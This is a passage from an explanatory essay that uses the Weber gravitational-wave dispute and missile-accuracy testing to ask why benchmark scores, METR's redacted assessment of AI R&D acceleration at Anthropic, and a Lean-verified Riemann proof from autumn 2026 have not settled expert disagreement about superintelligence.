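Franklin argues that physicists had the scientific criteria and used them. In *Experiment in Physics*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry written with Slobodan Perovic, he recounts that the critics had exchanged data and analysis programs and confirmed one another's results. They had also calibrated their detectors by injecting pulses of known energy, and had found those pulses in their recordings. Neither Weber nor the critics could find such pulses using Weber's preferred method of analysis.

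Weber replied that real waves might come in longer pulses than his critics expected, and that his method was better at finding long pulses. The critics then ran his method on their own data, searched explicitly for long pulses, and still found nothing.

Weber had also suggested in 1970 that a passing wave might release energy already stored in the bar, which would make his detector more sensitive than anyone had calculated. Ronald Drever and his colleagues tested this in two ways, according to Nautilus. For two months they injected pulses too weak to register, to see whether stored energy would amplify any of them enough to be noticed, but it never did. They also injected five equal pulses in a row, reasoning that the first should draw on the most stored energy and therefore look largest, but found no significant difference between them.

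Other problems came from Weber's own analysis. He admitted that a programming error had created false coincidences. He also reported coincidences between two detectors whose recordings turned out to have been made four hours apart, so no gravitational wave could have caused them. His procedure had evidently produced a signal from noise, and physicists could see this without knowing what real waves look like.

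Before Franklin raised his objection, Collins had argued in *Changing Order* that calibration itself depends on an assumption. An experimenter who injects an electrical pulse into a bar has to assume that the pulse acts on the bar as a gravitational wave would. One researcher rejected that assumption because the pulse pushed on one end of the bar, while a wave would act on all of it. He tried to calibrate his detector with the gravity of a small rotating bar instead. Weber accepted electrical calibration, but Collins thought he could have held out longer by refusing it. Collins thought he could have refused gravitational calibration too, since a mass rotating nearby is not a distant wave.

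In reply to Franklin, Collins denied saying that the critics were irrational or that replication is impossible. Franklin accepts that physicists applied no formal rule, and calls the case atypical because in most experiments nobody has reason to doubt the substitute signal. Both agree that people had to use judgment. Franklin thinks the evidence was good enough to make that judgment reasoned, while Collins thinks the evidence could have settled the matter only if people had also agreed on how to interpret it.

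Franklin is more convincing than Collins about Weber himself, mainly because of Weber's mistake with the recordings made four hours apart. It gave even a believer in the waves a reason to distrust his method, though it does not prove that his other coincidences were all false. Collins is right that a failed replication alone does little to persuade someone who doubts the instrument. The philosopher Nora Mills Boyd takes a position close to Franklin's in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics*, arguing that calibration need not be circular because experimenters start from tentative assumptions and revise them if later results conflict with them.

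### How the argument stopped

Collins credits Garwin with a large part in ending the dispute. Most physicists with negative results had conceded that their own lack of skill might be to blame. Collins writes that Garwin was the first to state in print, without hedging, that Weber was wrong, and that this seemed to prompt similar statements from others. In *Changing Order*, a member of a group that Collins identifies only as "Q", evidently Garwin's, says that an ordinary paper reporting that they had found nothing would have "just sunk without trace".

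By 1975 physicists had reached a consensus against Weber. A year later he published a detailed defense that addressed the complaint about thresholds. The excess at zero delay was only 2.1 standard deviations at the lowest threshold, but at least 3 over a wide range of higher thresholds. Standard deviations here measure how far a result exceeds what chance would usually produce. Nobody published an answer to this argument, though two physicists in Germany, Kafka and Schnupp, published a final negative result in 1978. They thought the question was already settled, but considered their result worth reporting because their experiment was "as similar to Weber's as possible", whereas all the others had differed from it in some way. Weber defended his findings until he died in 2000.

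His claim still helped later research, because physicists who disbelieved it cited the disagreement as a reason to build more sensitive detectors.

### Why physicists believed LIGO

LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, uses laser light to compare the lengths of two long perpendicular arms, which a passing gravitational wave stretches and squeezes by different amounts. On 14 September 2015, its detectors in Hanford, Washington, and Livingston, Louisiana, registered a signal at almost the same time, according to the American Physical Society's *Matters of Gravity* (2016). *Communicating the gravitational-wave discoveries of the LIGO-Virgo-KAGRA Collaboration* (2024) describes the source as two black holes, each about 30 times the mass of the Sun, that merged more than a billion light-years away. Physicists accepted the detection soon after it was announced in February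 2016, and three leaders of the work won the Nobel Prize in 2017.

In the decades between Weber and LIGO, other physicists claimed about half a dozen times to have seen gravitational waves with detectors more sensitive than Weber's. Each claim led to a fierce argument and was eventually rejected, according to Collins (2016), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*.

LIGO's team had several advantages. By 2015 hardly any physicist doubted that gravitational waves existed, because astronomers had spent decades watching a pair of dense stars, one of them a pulsar, spiral together as they would if they were losing energy to such waves. The regress had affected that evidence too. Kennefick (2014), in *Relativistic Lighthouses*, found that theorists who disagreed about the energy loss had looked to the observations to settle the dispute, and that most of them trusted the observations because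 the astronomer Joseph Taylor impressed them. But timing a pulsar with a telescope and measuring a tunnel with a laser have different weaknesses, so their agreement is stronger evidence than a result from another bar detector would have been.

Twice before 2015, organizers had also rehearsed a detection by adding fake signals to LIGO's data without telling the analysts, who studied them as possible discoveries. These exercises, which the physicists called the Equinox Event and Big Dog, tested the people and their methods as well as the machine, before anyone had a real signal to defend. They assumed that the substitute signal resembles a real wave, the same assumption that Collins thought Weber could have challenged.

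In 2015, Collins still thought science involved judgment. "Science is made by common sense, and not just by calculation", he told Cardiff University's *Studying the scientists*. Weber was right to expect gravitational waves, but LIGO's success did not vindicate his claim to have detected them. He had reported changes in length of around one part in 10¹⁶, according to *Robert Dicke and the naissance of experimental gravity physics, 1957-1967* (2016). The waves LIGO detected from black holes in 2015 changed the length of its arms by about one part in 10²¹, making the signal about 100,000 times weaker than the ones Weber had reported.

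### From the test site to the world

The argument over Weber was about whether his instrument worked. With a technology, everyone can agree on what happened in a test and still disagree about what will happen in use. Trevor Pinch, a sociologist who had worked with Collins, analyzed this problem in *Testing—One, Two, Three … Testing!* (1993). Engineers who crash a car with dummies inside have to project from the test to what will happen to people on the road. Pinch argued that the projection holds only if the test is similar enough to a crash on the road.

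A test always differs in some way from the situation it is meant to predict. A crash-test dummy, for example, has no muscles to tense before the impact, and someone has to decide whether this matters, because the crash test alone can't show it. A second test might, such as comparing dummy results with injuries from real accidents, but people would then have to agree that those accidents resemble the ones they want to predict.

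Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, applied similar reasoning to nuclear missiles in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). The United States tested its land-based missiles by shipping them from their silos to Vandenberg Air Force Base in California and firing them west across the Pacific to Kwajalein Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Instruments recorded where each dummy warhead landed. In a war, the missiles would have flown north from their silos over the Arctic to the Soviet Union.

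Small errors mattered because some war plans required the missiles to destroy Soviet silos built to withstand nearby nuclear explosions. Engineers measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the target in which half the warheads land. If a warhead destroys a silo whenever it lands within a distance *R*, and the errors scatter equally in all directions, its chance of destroying the silo is 1 − 0.5<sup>(*R*/CEP)²</sup>. If *R* is 300 meters, for example, a CEP of 200 meters gives a 79% chance. If the CEP in wartime were 400 meters, the chance would be 32%.

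Critics doubted that the accuracy figures from Kwajalein would hold for flights to the Soviet Union. The Earth's gravity varies slightly from place to place, and a missile's guidance system has to allow for the variation. An error in the map of gravity along the route could send every warhead off target in the same direction. Years of flights to one atoll would help engineers correct such errors on that route, but possibly not on the route over the Arctic. Critics also pointed out that technicians had prepared each test missile, that it carried instruments in place of the nuclear warhead, and that it flew alone in peacetime. James Schlesinger, then Secretary of Defense, told senators in 1974 that flights from the test range were not much help in determining accuracy against the Soviet Union.

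Defenders answered that the same physics governs a guidance system whichever direction the missile flies. Satellites and surveys had mapped the Earth's gravity, and laboratories had separately measured the errors of the gyroscopes and accelerometers, so engineers could calculate what would change on a northern route. This was a good answer, and it did not require the Kwajalein tests to replicate wartime conditions. But a critic could also question whether the gravity maps and laboratory measurements applied to a missile in wartime.

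The Air Force proposed a more realistic test, firing missiles from working silos in Montana over the western states and into the Pacific, but Congress refused to pay for it in 1974. Those flights would have resolved only the objections about silos and preparation, since the missiles would still have flown west. In 1962 a submarine, the USS *Ethan Allen*, had fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead that exploded over the Pacific. A treaty banned further nuclear explosions in the atmosphere the next year, after which only a nuclear war would have tested everything together.

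MacKenzie wanted to know whether someone who dug deep enough would reach "a solid foundation of technical fact" (quoted in Loukissas 2006, *Reading Response*), and he did not conclude that the missiles were inaccurate. The missile case offers little hope of finding a foundation that no critic could question. In 1989 MacKenzie had written that "a sufficiently determined critic can always find a reason to dispute any alleged 'result'". Because this applies to both sound and unsound results, the existence of a critic is little evidence of whether a result is sound. The critics of missile accuracy included people with opposite aims, from supporters of bombers, who wanted money for aircraft, to opponents of a nuclear first strike.

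A later argument over missile defense followed the same lines. Dodge (2013), in *Missile Defenses*, called the American system a "proven technology" because repeated tests had succeeded. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses* argued that complex software becomes reliable only when people use it operationally and correct the errors that emerge, and that even a slight change in operating conditions may produce new errors. The successful tests could not resolve that objection, because nobody can gain the experience of a real attack on a test range.

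### When people accept the similarity

People treat a test as evidence for a forecast only if they accept that the test resembles what is being forecast in the ways that matter. Someone who doesn't accept this can agree with every measurement and keep the same forecast. This applies to both encouraging and worrying tests, including AI benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems.

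People usually agree easily when they can watch the technology in use. Airliners fly every day and investigators study the crashes, so passengers don't need to settle whether a wind tunnel resembles the sky. Harrison's laser was an even easier case. When nobody can observe use beforehand, a strong theory can help people agree by showing which differences between the test and actual use matter, and how much. Missile engineers had such a theory for gravity, so they could turn a vague worry about the Arctic route into a calculable error. Nobody has a comparable theory of how complex software will fail in new conditions.

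People agree more easily on a substitute for the phenomenon being tested before they know which side the result will favor. LIGO's analysts rehearsed on fake signals when they had no discovery to defend, whereas Weber's critics asked him to accept calibration after he had staked his reputation on his claim to have detected gravitational waves. Agreement is also easier when several methods with different weaknesses give the same answer, because a doubter then needs a separate objection to each.

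Even then, a few people may never be persuaded. Weber wasn't, and the other physicists moved on without him.

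## Why have the AI results of 2025 and 2026 not settled it?

The autumn of 2026 brought three pieces of evidence stronger than most of what came before. In September GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, came close to a perfect score on a benchmark where no model had reached 1% in March. In early November outside reviewers reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Later that month Levent Alpoge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Few people deny any of this, but experts disagree about what it implies for systems that don't exist yet, and in Anthropic's case outsiders can't see most of the evidence.

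### A benchmark with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small game-like environments without instructions. Players have to find out by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning, so memorized knowledge helps less than in an exam. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people can solve every environment. The best AI model scored 0.50% when the benchmark was released in March, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July.

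On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra received two scores on ARC-AGI-3. To play the benchmark's games, a model needs a harness, software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and controls how much of the earlier play it can still see. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which treats every developer's model alike, and 99.9% with a harness that uses memory-management features OpenAI designed. ARC Prize published both scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and treats the lower one as the fair comparison with other models. The model was the same in both cases, so the 37-point gap comes from the harness.

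OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, meaning that scores on it have almost no room left to improve. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. The Next Web ran the skeptical headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026), and Gary Marcus also disputed that Astra is AGI.

Whether 62.7% or 99.9% is the better measure depends on what people want to know. Comparing models requires testing them all under the same conditions. But someone asking what AI can now do has good reason to include the harness, because customers use the whole product and a person taking the test would be allowed to remember the first half of the game. Skeptics worry that a developer who knows the benchmark may build aids that help only on that benchmark. Researchers could test this by trying the same harness on unfamiliar tasks of a different kind. If the advantage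 disappeared, the 99.9% would be weak evidence of a general ability to learn.

Even the lower score refutes anyone who said in March that models of this type could not learn to play unfamiliar games, but it doesn't show that Astra can learn an unfamiliar job. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the earlier example of language models that by 2018 were beating people on a reading-comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks. With a higher score, experts would still have to judge whether learning a game is similar enough to learning a job, and that kind of judgment divided the missile experts.

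### What METR found at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small team from METR studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, and on 5 November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team had benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, internal surveys, counts of code written, and about 15 interviews with key employees, according to the long extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

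Anthropic combines its models' scores on many benchmarks into one index, adapted from one that the research group Epoch AI publishes. METR estimated that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The size of the acceleration depends on which models an analyst includes and how the analyst combines their scores:

| Estimate | Acceleration |
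|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment for well-specified tasks | about 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Anthropic's index, including unreleased models | 1.9 times |
| Anthropic's technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 times |
| The same kind of analysis with other laboratories' models included | 1.4 times |
| Lowest and highest figures across METR's methods | 1.1 and 2.9 times |

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said its figure exceeds the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Those models are important to the dispute over whether progress is accelerating. Anthropic's earlier trend line was based on only eight models and rose about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, from the spring of 2026, was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of schedule, but Claude Opus 4.7, which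 followed it, was back within the margin of error. Mowshowitz, who finds the acceleration real and alarming, concedes that someone who looked only at public models could defend the view that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed.

The 1.4 is the most useful figure for a skeptic. A company that starts behind its rivals can speed up by catching up with them, without the whole field moving any faster. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) gives a financial example of how a group's growth rate can differ from those of its members. The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of about eightfold in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so much of the rise in the combined rate came from Anthropic's growing share, which did not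 require either company to speed up. Extending METR's result to AI as a whole would require evidence from several laboratories.

### Did AI cause the acceleration?

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the old pace was 1 and the new one is roughly 2, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 without AI.

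AI progress can also accelerate without AI doing the research. Epoch AI fitted different curves to four public measures of capability and found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration in three of them. This seemed to come from reasoning models, which use a technique people invented to work through a problem in steps before answering. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarizes METR's argument that a research breakthrough, a hiring spree or a store of new data might have started the more recent acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

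Employees' own accounts suggest a much larger effect. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated that the best internal model made them around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with a previous model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR gave these answers very little weight because respondents had put little effort into them and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. Researchers who take AI risk seriously had doubted such reports before. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a true fourfold gain in labor very unlikely, because staff would have to be as effective as if they did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast.

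Counting code doesn't rely on people's own sense of their productivity, but it requires other assumptions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used this figure to calculate that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed. He also disclosed that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had.

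### Will the acceleration compound?

The strongest inference from METR's findings came from Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Most of the dispute is about whether the acceleration will compound.

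A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the amount of progress needed for each doubling of speed. Suppose Anthropic now makes progress at twice its old speed, and that its speed will double again after it makes as much progress as it used to make in two years. That doubling takes one year. If each later doubling needs the same amount of progress, the next takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. If each doubling needs twice as much progress as the last, every doubling takes one year, and progress speeds up steadily without exploding. If each needs four times as much, the doublings take one year, then two, then four, and the acceleration fades.

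All three schedules begin with the same first year, so METR's measurement of roughly one doubling of speed fits any of them. The schedules differ in their assumptions about later returns, which I. J. Good left out of his argument in the 1960s and which METR's result doesn't measure.

Skeptics have reasons to expect the slower schedules. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, published in September 2026, the technologist Ramez Naam looked at how OpenAI's models performed on tasks from real research and judged the results flat. He wrote before METR had reported on Anthropic's unreleased models, so he may have lacked data that would have changed his mind. But both findings could also be correct, because METR measured well-specified tasks, in which someone has already decided what a good answer looks like. A model could improve rapidly at those while making little progress on research problems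 that nobody has yet defined clearly.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas make an economic case for diminishing returns. To illustrate the general idea, suppose AI makes 55% of the work in a laboratory 12 times as fast and doesn't speed up the other 45%. Work that took 100 days now takes 45 days plus 55/12, or about 50, so the laboratory works about twice as fast. If AI did that 55% instantly, the work would still take 45 days, and the laboratory would reach only 2.2 times its original speed. Its speed would then depend on how long it took to run experiments, finish training and decide what to try next. The example shows how a 12-fold gain on many tasks could fit with METR's twofold gain for the company.

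Proponents reply that the 45% will not stay out of AI's reach. METR looked for limits in algorithms, data, and computing power for training and experiments, and saw no evidence of a significant one in the next 12 months. Looking for limits is better than assuming there are none, but METR had changed its mind about particular bottlenecks several times as new information came in, and said it was not confident in the conclusion. It also said its estimate of the acceleration could be too high, because its index favors tasks that are easy to check and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, or too low, if AI takes over more kinds of research work.

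### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and state that they depended on missing material. The public version omits the analysis of possible bottlenecks and much of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. Readers can therefore see a good deal of the evidence that Anthropic sped up, but much less about why it did or what might slow it down again, which is where the forecasts differ.

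Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that publishing what drives the acceleration would reveal commercially sensitive information and might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This argument is reasonable, but a company hiding something embarrassing could also make it.

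People tend to fill the gaps left by redactions with what they already believe. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted material makes its case stronger. A skeptic can just as easily imagine that it contains qualifications to METR's conclusions. Since neither can check, both have to judge instead how likely METR would be to publish those conclusions if they were wrong.

METR's record gives some reason to trust it. In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on an employee survey with a small sample and poor framing. In November METR concluded that the company's August report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR accepts donations but no payment for this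 work, though AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes it harder to argue that its expectations biased the finding.

In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. It disagreed only about whether they might already have crossed an early warning threshold. This is some evidence against the objection a skeptic could raise, that METR exists to study dangerous AI and attracts people who expect to find it.

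Publishing everything might not have ended the argument either. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. But secrecy makes the disagreement harder to settle, because nobody outside Anthropic can rerun its last year of research. Physicists who doubted Joseph Weber, by contrast, could build their own detectors and exchange recordings.

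On 15 October, while METR was still working on the assessment, Anthropic announced a separate arrangement with looser terms. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk staff and can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of material such as customer data and details of how the company builds its models. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena the full report. A subpoena would let more people see the evidence, but the public might still have to rely on a few people's word.

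### A proof that anyone can check

By contrast, Alpoge published all of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November he released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. The proof would fill more than 250,000 printed pages, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*, so nobody could referee it in the ordinary way.

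Early news reports called the claim unverified, but they were out of date within a day. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. A computer can confirm that an argument is valid even if it proves the wrong theorem, so volunteers first wrote a separate file containing only the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpoge's theorem matched this statement exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same raw proof, which several checking programs written in different programming languages then accepted. The checkers worked on an inert copy so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere with them.

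Lean's checkers apply fixed rules of logic and have nothing in common with the statistical methods of a language model, so using one program to grade the other's work is not circular, though Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* acknowledges that it sounds that way. A bug in one checker is also unlikely to appear in another. Two of the checkers also come with a mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false result. The experimenter's regress is not much of a problem here, because mathematicians had reason to trust the checkers before anyone knew what the results would be.

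Individual mathematicians repeated the checks. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the code and knew of at least three other confirmations. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo found no errors either, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute will not award its million-dollar prize for a solution until the proof has been published, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it, so the delay casts no doubt on the proof.

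### How much of it was Claude's work?

The checks cover the theorem but don't show who found it. The Lean and Mathlib communities congratulated Alpoge and did not mention Claude. Public information about Claude's contribution comes mainly from Alpoge, who works for the company that makes Claude and published the day after the company's shares began trading. He says they worked together for about six weeks, he steered the search toward promising ideas, and Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He doesn't yet understand every argument in the proof, which fits his account, since he would probably understand them if he had done most of the work. He didn't say which version of Claude he used, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out.

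A dispute over credit had already arisen in September, when OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow. Alpoge had been working on the same problem with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, using AI models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Buckmaster said that OpenAI had used the same approach as they had. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that some people accused the company of using unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its tools, which OpenAI strongly denies. If an AI system finishes work that people started, a correct proof doesn't show how much the system could have done without them.

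Whether a person or the AI chose the approach matters more for forecasting superintelligence than the theorem itself. An AI that proves theorems with guidance from one of the few people who can recognize a promising approach is a very powerful tool. If an AI can also choose the approach, it could do the same in AI research and bring recursive self-improvement closer.

Elon Musk did not address this question when he declared that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun answered that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while no car can yet drive itself everywhere. His answer drew several objections, some of which NDTV collected. One user replied that the teenager had 17 years of training before the first lesson. Another pointed out that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers and, in his view, drive better than people.

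The objection about the passengers is partly right. A service that works in selected cities doesn't meet LeCun's standard, but a 17-year-old with 20 hours of practice would also drive poorly in a snowstorm, so he was asking more of the car than of the teenager. He argued more convincingly that companies have billions of hours of driving data and still can't match what a person learns in a few afternoons. That supports his belief that current methods learn inefficiently. It is a weaker argument about whether superintelligence has arrived, because the usual definition concerns what a system can do, not how much training it had.

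### What the evidence has closed

A single success is enough to refute the claim that AI cannot do something. People can no longer maintain that language models only rearrange known mathematics and could never help solve a great open problem, unless they dismiss Alpoge's account entirely. Some of the people building the technology also underestimated it. In August Anthropic said it was using Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis and did not expect those methods to produce a proof. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research who takes the risks of advanced AI very seriously, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

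The evidence has also ruled out some claims on the other side. Both METR and Anthropic contradict any claim that AI was already improving itself without people in October 2026. Employees told METR that AI was mainly assisting researchers, although there were signs of a larger independent role to come. McCandlish took METR's conclusion to be that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own".

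The claims that remain open are mostly about what happens outside test conditions. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl observed in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025) that recent gains had been most striking where a computer can easily verify the answer. All three results from the autumn of 2026 fit that description, since a game records a score, a benchmark has an answer key, and Lean checks whether a proof is valid.

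The pattern has two possible explanations, which support different forecasts. The first is that developers train models by rewarding answers that a computer can grade, so models may improve most at tasks of that kind, and progress on the rest may lag for a long time. The second is that models could be improving just as much in judgment, taste or the choice of a research question, but these gains leave little trace in the scores because they are hard to grade. Everybody will accept progress as proven only if somebody can grade it, so the results that are good enough to convince a skeptic come from the tasks that the skeptic already expected machines to master first.

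### When the standard changes

Skeptics who ask for a new achievement may be moving the goalposts, depending on what they said beforehand. If a skeptic said that AI would never prove a major theorem, and it then does, the skeptic was wrong and should say so. If the skeptic said only that a system must be able to prove theorems to count as intelligent, a proof removes that objection but doesn't show that the system is intelligent. Similarly, a driver must stop at red lights to pass a driving test, but stopping at them isn't enough to pass.

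LeCun has a fairly good defense against the charge of moving the goalposts. He had already used the comparison with the teenage driver in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), so he did not invent it to get around the proof. ARC Prize can make a similar defense. ARC-AGI-3 is its third benchmark, and by 2026 models had scored as high as 98% on the first. An organization that wants to measure progress needs a harder test once models approach the maximum score on the old one. ARC Prize would have moved the goalposts only if it had said that a high score would mean AGI.

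Standards can also shift without anyone deciding to change them. Bengio and his co-authors noted that capabilities which "would have seemed startling a year ago" had become footnotes in product updates. A person who gets used to each advance may look back on several years of rapid progress and remember no moment that called for a change of mind. People can partly guard against this by writing down in advance what would surprise them.

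Proponents, by contrast, lower the standard by accepting less than they originally predicted. In his announcement, Musk redefines superintelligence as one extraordinary feat rather than the ability to outdo people at nearly everything. Rodriguez does something milder when she explains METR's doubling. She cites an 87-year-old mathematics problem that AI had recently helped to settle, and says this is what METR means by two years of progress in one. But METR was describing the slope of a benchmark index, and solving a single problem, however old, is not evidence about a slope.

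Anthropic set a standard in advance, but people still disagreed about whether it had been met. The threshold in its safety policy is met when overall progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. In August, the company said its models had not reached the threshold. By early November, it was warning prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" it, while Cotra read METR's report as showing that it already had. The best estimate, 1.9, is just below the required 2, and the interval includes values above and below 2. Applying the threshold also requires deciding which earlier period was the fastest and whether a benchmark index measures overall progress.

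A test of good faith for both sides is whether someone who says a result barely moved them because they expected it can also say how much the opposite result would have moved them. Mowshowitz wrote that METR's findings moved him only slightly, because he had expected something like them. That is a legitimate response, but it implies that the opposite finding should have moved him much more. Suppose someone is 80% confident of a fast takeoff, is 95% sure that METR will find an acceleration, and rises only to 82% when it does. To be consistent, they would have had to drop to about 42% if METR had found no acceleration. A skeptic who is unmoved by the Riemann proof because it was bound to happen sooner or later should likewise be able to say how much a failure would have raised their doubts.

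## How many experts are skeptical?

An AI researcher can doubt that superintelligence is possible, that it is near, or that it is dangerous, and most surveys measure only one or two of these doubts. Depending on the question, skeptics make up between a few percent and about three quarters of researchers. The share also depends on who replied and when, and most replies to the large surveys came before the results of 2026.

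### Doubt that AGI is possible

At a 2006 Dartmouth College conference marking 50 years of AI research, the organizers asked the audience how soon machines would simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence, and 41% of the 123 people who voted chose "never". Müller and Bostrom (2016) published those figures in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, alongside their own survey from 2012 and 2013, which 170 of 549 people answered. Müller and Bostrom asked by what year there would be a 50% chance of a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and only 4% ticked "never". For a 90% chance, 16.5% did, so most of those people thought such a machine was possible but doubted that it was nearly certain.

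The news site Cybernews polled 103 authors of AI papers from October 1 to 9, 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, four of them (3.9%) thought nobody could ever build AGI, while 22.3% thought it already existed.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put the question differently, asking its expert panel how likely it was that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists. The institute reported their median estimate, 80%, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The other 20% includes the chance that AGI arrives later, that research halts, or that some panelists refuse to agree, so it doesn't measure disbelief in AGI alone.

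Outright disbelief seems rarer now than in 2006, but these polls can't show by how much, because they surveyed different people and asked different questions. The Dartmouth question covered every aspect of human intelligence, which some respondents may have taken to include feelings, while the later questions were about tasks and jobs.

### Doubt about when and how

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, in which the group wrote to researchers who had published at six leading AI venues and about 15% of them, or 2,778 people, took part. AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group wrote to 19,874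 addresses, received 2,052 replies (10%), and analyzed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

AI Impacts asks when "unaided machines" will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks other respondents when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table shows the year in which each reaches a 50% chance, together with the median answer on danger:

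| Answers collected | Every task | Every occupation | Median chance of human extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| Autumn 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

In the 2023 round, each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reaches 50% in 2047. The reported years are therefore not simply the dates that the middle respondent gave.

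The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is strange, since an occupation is made up of tasks. A writer could use the same survey to make AI researchers look skeptical by citing 2098, or the opposite by citing 2042. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. They suggest that people may become more cautious after thinking through particular jobs, as the occupation group had to, or may picture companies adopting the machines even though they were asked to ignore adoption.

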